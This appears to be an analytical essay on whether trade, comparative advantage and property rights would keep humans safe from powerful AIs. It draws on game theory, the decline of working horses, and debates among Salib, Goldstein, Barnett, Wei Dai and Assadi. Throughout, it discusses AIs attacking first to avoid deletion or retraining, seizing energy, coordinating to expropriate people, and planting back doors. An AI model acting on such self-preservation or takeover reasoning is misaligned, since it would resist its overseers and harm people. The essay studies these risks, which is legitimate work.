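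### Peace through small trades

Salib and Goldstein consider a less lopsided conflict, which either the AI or humanity might win. The version of their article published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026 starts from current law, under which companies own their AIs and may delete or retrain them at will. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect to be deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to attack first, and people who understand this have a reason to attack before it does. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

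They represent the choice with these payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If both attack, they get 1,000 each, but they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

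Salib and Goldstein show that a law against deleting AIs would secure only a fragile peace. Suppose the law guarantees an exploited AI 1,500 and leaves people 3,500. The AI is then better off obeying than fighting back, and people still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But the law would fail if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need more than 1,000 to accept exploitation, which would leave people less than 3,000. People would then do better to leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. They would also give up something every day under the law, so the AI could expect them to repeal it.

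Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A promise never to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from such a trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

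This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but it can keep the total from ever reaching 5,000. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − d) today, where d is now the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that traded every day would meet that condition even if it discounted the future at 24 percent a year, but one that traded once a year would need a discount rate below 0.06 percent. The argument therefore works only if trade is frequent as well as long-lasting.

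The argument treats the prize for attacking as a fixed sum while the gains from trade keep adding up. This is harder to justify, because land, mines and power plants go on producing after someone seizes them. In the example where a person's trade was worth 3 a year and their resources 40 a year, the AI would have gained 5,001 from trade after 1,667 years, but 66,680 from the seized resources. Repetition favors trade only if each round of trade is worth more than the seized resources would yield in the same time. The fixed prize of 5,000 could instead stand for the value of everything those resources will ever produce, but then the prize would have to be much larger, and the gains from small trades might never add up to as much.

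Even if the gains from trade exceed the prize, peace is not certain. The game becomes a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to attack if the other is about to attack. After 1,667 trades, the margin in favor of peace is tiny. A side that thought the other was equally likely to attack or cooperate would expect 3,000 from attacking and only about 2,500 from trading. At even odds, trade is the better choice only if it is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 trades.

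Salib and Goldstein recognize that fear could ruin a peace that benefits both sides. They suggest granting AIs rights early, while people could still exploit them safely. People would be giving something up, so this would be more convincing than a promise.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade can make people less willing to fight. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. However, neither side in these conflicts had machines that could cheaply replace the other.

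### Scarce chips and scarce energy

The trade also has to continue. An AI could buy land or computers from people even if it had no use for their work, and buying them peacefully might take fewer resources than a war. But Salib and Goldstein point out that such trade ends once the AI owns the resources it wants. For trade to protect people in the long run, their work has to stay valuable.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people might remain better than AIs at some jobs for longer than expected. Training data may be hard to get for some work, and human hands may be better suited than robots to some delicate tasks. AIs trained on human writing might even prefer to have people do certain things. But Salib and Goldstein expect these advantages to run out eventually, so they base their long-run case on comparative advantage, partly following the economist Noah Smith.

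They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers. There are infinitely many primes, so it never runs out of valuable work, and any resources it uses for maintenance could have gone to finding primes. It might therefore hire people to look after the servers in exchange for something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula.

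Whether trade would protect people depends on which resources are scarce. Unlike a human expert, an AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time. It is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy. An AI short of chips can save some by giving work to people, who can live without advanced chips. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy does better to do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

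Suppose a robot needs 2 hours on an advanced chip and 1 unit of energy to repair a server. A person doing the same repair needs no advanced chips but uses 10 units of energy to stay alive during the job.

| | Robot's cost to the AI | Person's cost to the AI | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips: a chip-hour is worth 10, a unit of energy 1 | 21 | 10 | Person |
| Scarce energy: a chip-hour is worth 1, a unit of energy 10 | 12 | 100 | Robot |

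The robot's cost is the replacement cost of the person's work, and the person's cost is the upkeep cost. When chips are scarce, the replacement cost is higher than the upkeep cost, so the AI has a reason to keep the person. When energy is scarce, the replacement cost is far lower than the upkeep cost. The two costs are equal when a chip-hour is worth 4.5 units of energy.

The free-labor gain would also matter most if chips were scarce, because the AI would then have a use for human workers, and coercion seems poorly suited to careful work like looking after servers.

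But an AI that is short of chips has a strong reason to make more of them. As it does, chip-hours lose value relative to energy, which brings the AI closer to the point where people are no longer worth hiring. The robot also may not need many advanced chips. If it ran mostly on ordinary chips and needed an advanced one for only 0.2 hours, it would use resources worth 3 to the AI in the first row of the table, compared with 10 for the person.

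Salib and Goldstein also note that a capable AI short of energy might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips again. They think more powerful AIs would generally face fewer shortages, and so would be less likely to lack something people need. They may be right, but an AI with endless uses for resources would always be short of something, and the theory of comparative advantage doesn't ensure that people could do without it.

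Salib and Goldstein believe that if chips did stay scarce, trade could make people immensely wealthy, because AIs would pay well for the maintenance of valuable equipment and could pay in scientific discoveries. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a much gloomier result with another formal model, of an economy of people and several kinds of AI agent. In that model, superintelligent agents that are more powerful than everyone else bring the others no economic benefit in any equilibrium. The two works differ on whether an AI that could help people enormously would have any reason to do so.

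### When the AI becomes too powerful

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain every AI. If the first AIs considered for rights could overpower people with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade, granting them rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They think only an extremely powerful AI would fit this description. It would have to possess weapons that could defeat people before they had time to destroy the resources it wanted, or have no shortage of anything.

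The argument's own example of scarce energy suggests that the gains from trade could disappear much sooner. An AI can find human workers too expensive to keep while it is still short of energy and able to lose a war. In that case, the risk and cost of fighting might deter it from attacking people, but trade would not.

Trade could also help an AI stop needing people. An AI with property rights could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight and a requirement to report how it uses its computing power. They also suggest that the law could stop AIs from getting better at some of the jobs that people still do best, so that AIs would keep needing people. Such a law could keep human work valuable, but only while people were strong enough to enforce it.

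## The case that people would go the way of working horses

Several writers think people's work could lose its value, as the work of horses did when engines replaced them. A horse could pull a plow or a cart as well in 1950 as in 1900, and it still had a comparative advantage over a tractor at some jobs. But the work of most horses was no longer worth the cost of their feed and care, so owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter.

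A worker can have a comparative advantage and still produce less than its upkeep costs. In an invented example, a horse can plow 1 acre or cart 10 loads in a day, while a tractor can plow 10 acres or cart 15 loads. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up two-thirds of an acre of plowing for each load it carts, while the horse gives up only a tenth of an acre. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in carting. If it carts 10 loads, it saves two-thirds of a tractor-day, enough to plow 6.7 acres. The horse is still not worth keeping if its upkeep costs more than that plowing is worth.

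A horse that does a farm's carting frees the tractor to plow. If the carting the horse does in a day would take the tractor two-thirds of a day, and the farmer can't get a second tractor, the horse's work is worth as much as the extra plowing. But if the farmer can rent another tractor for 12 a day, the horse's work is worth at most 8, the rent for two-thirds of a day. If the rent falls to 6, the horse's work is worth at most 4. A farmer who pays 5 a day to keep the horse would then be better off without it, even though its comparative advantage in carting is as large as before.

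### How the argument developed

The economist Wassily Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used horses to show that productivity figures can mislead. If farmers bring in the same harvest with fewer horses each year, the harvest per horse keeps rising even as farmers get rid of the horses. Leontief saw the same pattern among telephone operators. In thirty years, automatic switchboards had cut the number needed to handle a million long-distance calls from several thousand to a few dozen, and calls per operator would be highest when only one operator was left. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that an employer still needs the workers.

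Leontief also doubted that lower pay could protect jobs for long. He thought a general wage cut would slow the adoption of machines only temporarily, because the machines would keep improving and even "dirt-cheap labor" could not compete with them in many operations. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would cease to be the most important factor in production, just as horses had lost their place on farms. In a 1982 passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he explained that he expected a break with the past because earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers were starting to replace mental work too.

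This forecast was wrong about the next few decades. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and then mostly stayed well below that, and median real wages did not fall. But the computers of 1982 could do very little of the mental work that people were paid for, so the forecast's failure is weak evidence about machines that can do most of it.

In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) wrote that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage "did not pay their feed", let alone the cost of breeding replacements. Clark then asked why unskilled people had done so much better, even though machines had taken over many of their jobs too. Threshing by hand, for example, had taken up as much as a quarter of farm labor in England before machines replaced it by the 1860s. Yet unskilled wages rose faster than skilled ones.

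Clark's explanation was that people had abilities machines lacked. They could recognize and handle objects, so they still cooked fast food and stocked supermarket shelves, and they could deal with other people, so businesses still wanted them in shops and call centers. Falling birth rates also slowed growth in the supply of workers. Clark warned that this might not last, and that if computing kept getting cheaper, unskilled workers might eventually have to live on charity. Computers have since become good at conversation, which weakens people's advantage in dealing with other people.

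Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007) of Clark's book used the example of working horses to challenge arguments from comparative advantage. A commenter objected that horses can't retrain for many jobs and "don't raise a stink" when their owners sell them to the glue factory. The reply was that nobody knows how adaptable people will be, so comparative advantage can only be a starting point.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) applied Clark's example to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They added that an AI might remove people to make room for a better trading partner. People similarly displace animals when they clear a forest to build homes.

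Comparative advantage gives an AI no reason to reject this option, just as it gave Freedonia no reason to leave Sylvania's wheat fields alone. In the horse and tractor example, the farmer spends 5 a day feeding a horse that carts 10 loads. If a tractor rents for 6 a day, the same 5 would pay for five-sixths of a day, enough to cart 12.5 loads. The farmer gains from the horse's work but would gain more by spending the feed money on a tractor.

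Yudkowsky makes a related point about selling an Oreo to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Arnault would pay $77 for it only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't buy one for less from anyone else. Similarly, an AI would pay people no more for their work than it would cost to replace it.

### Why railways increased the number of horses

For most of the nineteenth century, the growing number of working horses seemed to show that new machines were good for existing workers. Clark estimates that Britain had about 1 million working horses early in the century and 3.25 million in 1901, after seventy years of railway building.

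Trains did take some jobs from horses quickly. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did three years later, after the railway opened. But trains also brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The blog post *Horse drawn society* (richardjohnbr, 2008) quotes the historian F. M. L. Thompson, who wrote that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". The London and South Western Railway paid 23 percent more for a horse in 1872 than five years earlier. The number of horses in British transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

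Railway companies still needed horses long after motor trucks came into use. In 1924, the London, Midland and Scottish Railway had 10,000 locomotives, 10,000 horses and only about 1,000 motor vehicles, according to a text by the historian David Edgerton in Solitary Way's *David Edgerton* (2008).

Farms also used more horses. The number of farm workhorses rose from 940,000 in 1871 to 1.09 million in 1901, according to census figures in A Vision of Britain through Time's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*. In England and Wales the number kept rising until about 1910, even though farmers were plowing over 2 million fewer acres than in 1881. Evans (1951), in *Horses on Farms Today*, attributes this partly to new horse-drawn harvesting machines, such as mowers and binders.

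Economists call two things *complements* if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Trains replaced horses on long routes but complemented them on short ones, and the second effect was larger. By 1900, there were seventy years of sound evidence that engines created work for horses, but it came from engines that ran on rails. People who expect AI to raise wages because earlier machines did are relying on the same kind of evidence, which is reassuring only if AI leaves people as much work as trains left to horses.

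### How long the decline took

Cars, trucks and tractors could do the work that trains had left to horses. Olmstead and Rhode traced the result on American farms in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). The table puts their figures beside British ones, including those a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1951). The rows cover different areas and different kinds of horse, so they can't be added together.

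| Horses counted | Earlier number | Later number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US farm horses and mules | 26.7 million (1918) | under 3 million (1960) | Olmstead and Rhode |
| US horses off farms | 3.45 million (1910) | 380,000 (1925) | Olmstead and Rhode |
| All working horses in Britain | 3.25 million (1901) | under 2 million (1924) | Clark |
| Farm workhorses in Great Britain | 1.09 million (1901) | 784,000 (1931) | A Vision of Britain through Time |
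| Farm workhorses in England and Wales | nearly 1 million (1910) | 289,000 (1950) | Evans |
| Farm workhorses in the United Kingdom | 724,000 (1939) | 397,000 (1950) | Hansard |

The number of horses fell much faster in towns than on farms. In the United States, the number off farms fell by 89 percent in fifteen years, while the number on farms took about four decades to fall by a similar share. Poorer regions replaced working animals later, and in 1948–49 animals still supplied about 86 percent of the world's power for pulling plows and carts.

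Tractors were only one cause of the decline in farm horses. England and Wales had fewer than 20,000 tractors in 1930, and Evans thinks the earlier decline came mostly from motor transport on the roads and from farmers plowing less land.

Farms changed slowly partly because early tractors could do only part of a horse's job. These huge machines could plow but could not work between rows of growing crops. In 1924, International Harvester's Farmall solved that problem, and it could also power the equipment it towed. Rubber tires, introduced in the 1930s, made tractors better at hauling. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most American farms no longer needed horses.

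The real price of horses also fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Tractors and the land they freed increased harvests, which lowered the price of crops, including feed. Cheaper horses and cheaper feed both made horses better value for farmers who still used them, which delayed the switch to tractors. Leontief expected a wage cut to delay the replacement of workers in the same way.

Cheap horses from elsewhere lowered prices even in places that had hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved in five years because northern farms and cities needed fewer animals. Tractor dealers in California accepted horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South. A worker's pay can therefore collapse before any machine does that worker's job.

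Breeders reacted long before most farmers did. Olmstead and Rhode calculated the ratio of the price of a grown horse to the cost of raising a colt to age three. When this ratio fell permanently by 10 percent, the number of colts per horse fell by about 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed studs as they had ten years before. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the horse population.

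A count of working animals would have understated the shift from horses to tractors. In 1940, 53 percent of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5 percent had a tractor and no animals. But in the mid-1920s, horses already made up only 15 to 30 percent of the pulling power that farmers were adding. The horses working in 1940 were largely left over from earlier investment, and the average age of working horses had risen from about 9 in 1923 to over 12 in 1935. If people's work were losing its value in the same way, we might see it in what employers invested in and whom they trained well before it affected the number of people with jobs.

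### Feed, land and the driver's time

A horse needed about 3 acres of cropland for its feed. At the peak in 1915, American horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres, and those on farms also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres of cropland, and farmers had turned most of the pasture over to cattle. Replacing farm horses and mules with tractors added about 30 percent to the cropland available for other uses. In England and Wales, where land was scarcer, the decline in working farm horses between 1939 and 1950 freed roughly 780,000 acres, assuming 3 acres a horse.

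Olmstead and Rhode point out that this was not all profit, because farmers then had to pay for tractors and fuel. In 1955 those costs came to about 6 percent of what farmers spent on production and living. But most of the cost of keeping tractors was for oil and steel, which took up hardly any farmland.

Even if tractors had run on crops, they would have used land more efficiently than horses. Evans mentions an estimate that 5 acres of potatoes could make enough alcohol to run a tractor for 1,000 hours, or 200 hours an acre. A horse that worked 600 hours a year on the produce of 3 acres also provided 200 hours an acre, but it supplied about 1 horsepower and the tractor up to 20. Tractors rarely ran at full power, and the horses in question had light work, so the tractor's advantage in work per acre would have been less than twentyfold, but still large enough to give a farmer short of land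 a reason to replace the horses.

A working horse needed human labor as well as feed. Evans recorded expenses on a small sample of farms in the English Midlands from 1948 to 1950, where keeping a horse cost about £24 in the first year and £26 in the second. Feed and grazing made up a little over two-thirds of that, and most of the rest paid for the time people spent looking after the horse. The horse also needed someone to drive it.

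Evans found that an hour of work by a man and a horse cost only about three-fifths as much as an hour by a man and a tractor. Suppose the hourly costs were 3 and 5, and the tractor plowed four times as much in an hour. Plowing the area the horse covers in an hour would then cost 3 with the horse and 1.25 with the tractor. If the man's wage made up 2 of the horse team's 3, plowing with the horse would cost 2 even if the horse were free, so the farmer would still use the tractor.

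Horses were in a worse position than Clark's account suggests. At some jobs, no wage would have been low enough to keep them employed, because they wasted the time of the person working with them. Human workers could cause an AI the same problem if they tied up equipment or needed instructions and checking. The AI might then be better off without them, even if they worked for free.

Horses disappeared from farms even though there was plenty of work to do. British farmers greatly expanded their plowed land during the Second World War, and the pulling power available on farms in England and Wales rose from 1.5 million horsepower in 1939 to 5.8 million in 1950. Over the same period, the share that came from horses fell from 39 to 5 percent. So even unlimited demand for work would not guarantee demand for a particular kind of worker.

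### Are people more adaptable than horses?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote *AGI will not make labor worthless*, expects people to do much better than horses did, mainly because AIs are less similar to people than engines were to horses. Tabarrok does not think high wages are guaranteed, however.

Two kinds of worker are *perfect substitutes* if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. If AIs were perfect substitutes for people, an AI that could replace ten programmers could also replace exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks engines came close to this with horses, because they were roughly 100 times better at everything. He thinks AIs, by contrast, might be 1,000 times better than people at programming and only twice as good at something else. People could then specialize in the work where AIs had the smallest advantage, and adding more AIs would let each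 person produce more. Tabarrok accepts that wages could still fall if the price of what people made dropped faster than their output rose.

The farm records do not fit this description of engines. Olmstead and Rhode call the early tractor and the horse "imperfect substitutes", and the tractor's advantage varied widely between jobs even after tractors improved. In Evans's survey, horses spent 62 percent of their working hours carting, where frequent stops canceled much of the tractor's speed advantage. They spent less than 8 percent plowing, and much of that was in awkward corners. Some farmers also kept horses for ground too wet for tractors. Horses had specialized as the theory of comparative advantage predicts, but the number on farms in England and Wales still fell by almost half between 1939 and 1950.

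Horses therefore kept a niche because they differed from the machine, but it was too small to support them all. Tabarrok could fairly answer that people are far more versatile than horses and would have many more niches. But we can't tell from what happened to horses how many of those niches would pay people enough to live on.

A further problem is that AIs can be copied. In Tabarrok's argument, an extra person is useful because they free an AI to do something it does better. That is valuable only if AIs are scarce. Raising a human worker takes about twenty years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, but starting another copy of an AI takes only minutes. If running the copy costs less than keeping the person, the AI's owner can run another copy instead of using the person to free an existing one.

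Horses had the same disadvantage to a lesser degree. Breeders could not have met a surge in demand nearly as quickly as tractor manufacturers could. A colt took about three years to reach working age, while the number of American firms making tractors grew from 6 in 1905 to 186 in 1921. In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of the best-selling Fordson tractor from $625 to $395.

Comparing twenty years with a few minutes exaggerates the difference, because each running copy needs chips and electricity. As Salib and Goldstein argue, an extra person can still free an AI for better work while chips are scarce, but the shortage may not last.

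Tabarrok also argues that technology makes people more productive in a way it never could horses, since a horse "can't drive a tractor". Food became much cheaper in the twentieth century, but farmers still earned a living because machines let each of them grow much more. Investment in new equipment should likewise raise the output of both people and AIs.

Horses did benefit from new equipment for a long time. On a canal, a horse could pull about fifty times as much as it could on a road. Breeders also made farm horses heavier and stronger. Then manufacturers began designing equipment for tractors. A horse could not pull a combine harvester or power the machines that a tractor could drive. As old horse-drawn tools wore out, farmers usually replaced them with tractor tools, and in the wet spring of 1951 some who wanted to sow with horses no longer had the drills. Village blacksmiths were retiring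 too, with nobody to take over from them, so even farmers who wanted to keep a horse had trouble getting it shod.

Tractors needed drivers, so people could earn a living operating them. But Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had reduced the need for farm labor by the equivalent of about 1.7 million workers. Workers who were no longer needed could look for jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI can operate new equipment itself, buyers will compare equipment that helps a person with equipment that needs nobody. Technology will keep raising people's wages only if equipment that helps a person remains worth buying.

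Tabarrok expects people to move up to more abstract work, such as running a laboratory or a company staffed by AIs. This is plausible while AIs do those jobs badly, but it assumes there will always be a level of work that AIs have not reached, which is the point in dispute.

Finally, Tabarrok notes that horses owned nothing. When engines made the economy richer, the gains went to people, who spent very little of them on work that horses could do. People own today's AIs and could spend the gains on each other's services. They might prefer a human waiter or a handmade chair, or pass laws that reserve some jobs for people.

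This is a much better reason to expect people to fare differently from horses, but it depends on people keeping what they own. An AI that owned itself, or that could take what it wanted, would not have to share its gains. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a much smarter AI might not need to break the law, because it could trick people into a series of trades that respected their property rights but left them with almost nothing.

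### What horses could not do

The history of horses is a clear counterexample to the claim that a comparative advantage guarantees a worker's upkeep. We cannot infer from it how likely people are to meet the same end, because horses had no say in what happened to them. A horse's "wage" is only a figure of speech, because the farmer owned the horse, the land that fed it and whatever it produced. The farmer also decided whether it would have foals.

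A horse that held secure title to its own 3 acres could have gone on eating after cheap tractors made its work nearly worthless, just as a farm family can live off its own land when nobody will buy its labor. To get rid of the horse, the farmer would have had to take or buy its land. Cheap machines gave farmers a reason to stop keeping horses, but farmers could act on it only because they already owned everything the horses lived on.

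Leontief thought this difference was decisive. According to the 1979 article, "Human beings are not horses; they can reason", and in a democracy they can vote. Americans had already absorbed much labor-saving technology by working less. The average week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, while pay rose. Leontief did not expect the market alone to keep shortening hours, and proposed that government do so and support family incomes. This proposal is realistic if people control the machines, but it would not help against an AI that could ignore the government.

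The way horses disappeared also differs from what people would face. In the United States, their numbers fell mainly because owners bred fewer of them. Unlike Yudkowsky's horses, most apparently did not go to the glue factory, at least at first. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 percent, of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. The share later rose but never reached half. Slaughter was more common in Britain. Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse* cites a report by the Blue Cross, an animal charity, that slaughterers killed 719,500 farm horses between 1939 and 1952, nearly as many as were working on British farms when the war began.

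American farmers could wait for their working horses to die out, because a horse lived for perhaps 18 years and its owner could choose not to breed or buy another. An AI that wanted people's land would have to wait much longer, and people would go on having children unless it stopped them. If it could not wait for people to die out, it would have to leave them the land, buy it or take it by force.

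Some farmers kept horses they hardly needed. On three of the farms in Evans's survey, six horses did only 460 hours of work between them in the second year, at a cost of about £15 each. They were useful if a tractor broke down, and Evans worried that without horses Britain would struggle to grow food if a war cut off its oil. An AI might keep some people in reserve for similar reasons, but it would need only as many as the emergency required.

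Many American farmers also kept their old horses out of affection after buying a tractor, and by 1999 the country had 5.3 million horses again, almost all of them for recreation. Tabarrok expects a lasting demand for human company and handmade goods, which would support people similarly. But people paid for those horses because they liked them, and an indifferent AI has no such fondness for people. The demand would have to come from other people, and it would last only as long as they had something to spend.

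## The case that property and law protect people whose work is not needed

Unlike horses, people own property they could live off, as long as no AI took it. Several writers think AIs would leave it alone because they would lose more than they gained by stealing it.

The researcher Matthew Barnett holds this view despite being pessimistic about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett gives a two-in-three chance that wages will fall that low within a century, but is still broadly optimistic because people could live on investments, government welfare and charity. However, Barnett writes that welfare and charity look most promising if AIs support human well-being, and does not rule out that people will lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. If AIs were indifferent to human well-being, people would depend mostly on their investments, so they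 would need AIs to respect their ownership.

### Why a selfish AI might respect property

Barnett gave reasons to expect this in a 2024 discussion under *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky's post arguing that trade would not save people. Barnett imagined a man who cares about nobody else and would trade a stranger's life for a dollar. The man still obeys the law, because otherwise he might go to prison and fewer people would do business with him. An AI's indifference to people therefore does not by itself give it a reason to break the law.

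The man behaves well because other people can punish him. Barnett thinks other AIs could restrain superintelligent AIs in the same way, under laws that had developed from ours, but does not expect human courts to do so. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms early, so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people.

AIs might protect people's property because they would worry about the precedent that taking it would set. Barnett argues that we let Jeff Bezos keep his billions for this kind of reason, not out of kindness. If a government could take all of his money, other owners would wonder what stopped it from taking theirs.

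How well fear of precedent protects people depends on how much they own. Suppose AIs own 99 percent of all wealth and people own 1 percent. If the AIs seize people's share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, each AI becomes about 1 percent richer. The seizure is a bad deal for an AI if it raises that AI's chance of losing everything by more than 1 percentage point. But if people owned half of all wealth, the AIs would double their wealth by taking it, and the added risk would have to exceed 50 percentage points to deter them. So fear of precedent protects people least while they still own most things, although AIs might then be too weak to seize their property.

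The calculation changes if one AI can keep everything it steals. If there were 1,000 equally rich AIs, one that took people's 1 percent would become about eleven times as rich. It would gain on average even if it had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. To deter it, the other 999 would have to make punishment nearly certain. They would have good reason to stop a rival from growing so rich, but each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others. AIs would therefore have to cooperate to protect people's property, just as they would to divide it among themselves.

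### Could AIs agree to cut people out?

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that if AIs grew rich lawfully, they would eventually produce everything, while people produced nothing and lived on what they owned or on taxes that AIs paid. The AIs would then have more to consume or invest if they all switched to a system that gave people nothing. People would be safe only if the AIs could not coordinate the switch, and Wei Dai doubted that such capable AIs would find coordination hard.

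Barnett replied that AIs would not form such a neat group. More intelligent AIs cost more to run, so their makers would give each one only as much intelligence as its job required. Some would be far more intelligent than people, others would be no more intelligent, and the most capable might not produce most of the economy's output. Barnett also thought organizing quadrillions of AIs would be very difficult.

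If no obvious line separated productive AIs from unproductive people, a coalition might form along some other line. Barnett suggested that it might set workers against property owners, a conflict that already exists. That would hardly help people who lived on income from their property and did no work, because they would be among the owners.

Wei Dai gave two reasons to doubt that variety would protect people. First, highly capable AIs might have learned to align or control less capable ones, so that large groups would act almost as one AI. Second, once AIs had discovered nearly everything useful, they could foresee any remaining shocks to their society and check whether robbing people would ever cause them trouble. If they were confident it would not, the added risk in the earlier calculation would be close to zero, and even a tiny gain would make the robbery worthwhile.

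We also cannot infer much from the number of AIs about how hard it would be for them to agree, because a company can run millions of copies of one model and change them all with a single update. A quadrillion AIs might have only a few dozen distinct sets of goals, or they might have billions. Barnett's argument is much stronger if they have many sets of goals.

Barnett had suggested that wages might stay high if AIs coordinated to limit the growth of their own population. Another participant pointed out that AIs able to enforce such a limit could probably also agree to take people's property. Barnett's case for property doesn't depend on AIs limiting their numbers, but people can't count on AIs being able to coordinate only when it helps people.

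### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi makes a fuller version of the precedent argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi thinks people could do no work at all and still be safe, because AIs that owned property would want property in general to stay secure.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take this property, and could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't take it mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property and work and invest less.

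Assadi's evidence for how bad this could be comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. There was also a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, so this is good evidence that robbing producers is ruinous but weaker evidence about robbing people who produce nothing.

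Salib and Goldstein give another example, in which taking one group's property did harm others. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized everything they owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. People who owed money to AIs, or held shares alongside them, might be partly protected in the same way. But the damage to Portuguese trade did not stop the Inquisition, which kept the assets it seized and used them to find more victims.

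In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) pressed Assadi on why the AIs would not rob only those who produced nothing, since an AI that still did useful work would have little to fear from this. Assadi answered that such an AI would expect newer models to make it obsolete, leaving it with savings but no work, like the people it had helped to rob. A rule that let the strong rob those who do no useful work would therefore threaten every AI that expected to become obsolete.

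Filan replied that makers might design AIs to be easy to upgrade, so they never became obsolete. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. But engineers can design AIs for upgrades, whereas human brains did not evolve for that purpose. Filan also thought that AI progress might eventually reach a limit, though both considered this remote. After that, the best AIs would no longer risk being replaced by better ones.

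Even AIs that would never become obsolete might need the work of weaker AIs that could. Suppose the best AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. If the best AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher pay because they feared being robbed next. Filan suggested that the best AIs could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck those computers, and that an economy would always need small, cheap models for simple repetitive work.

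According to both replies, the best AIs have a reason to keep the weaker AIs happy. This reason protects people only if the weaker AIs see a theft from people as a threat to themselves. The best AIs might try to reassure the weaker ones by paying them in advance or sharing what they took from people. A weaker AI would have good reason to distrust such an offer if it planned to save for its own obsolescence, but not if it would happily let a better model replace it.

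The fear of setting a precedent that could hurt them in the distant future may not change people's behavior much. Filan pointed out that people keep killing pigs, even though powerful AIs might one day treat people the same way. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs would know that more capable ones were coming. But Filan believed that most people who work on AI risk, and so have thought about it, still eat meat, though this is only an impression.

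### When the precedent would not matter

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else together, because it could then kill everyone and leave nobody to lose trust in it. An AI might gain that much power if AI began improving its own software at an accelerating rate, without needing more chips. Assadi gives that a chance of 5 to 10 percent, partly because AI progress has so far relied on more computing power and data. Even on this estimate, people face a sizable risk that the precedent argument does not address.

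The argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate perfectly, because they would no longer need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make perfect coordination possible. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree if they can't prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, or can't guarantee that they will keep a promise. AIs might share their code to prove their intentions, but neural networks are hard to understand, even for the AI that runs on them. They might also build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it.

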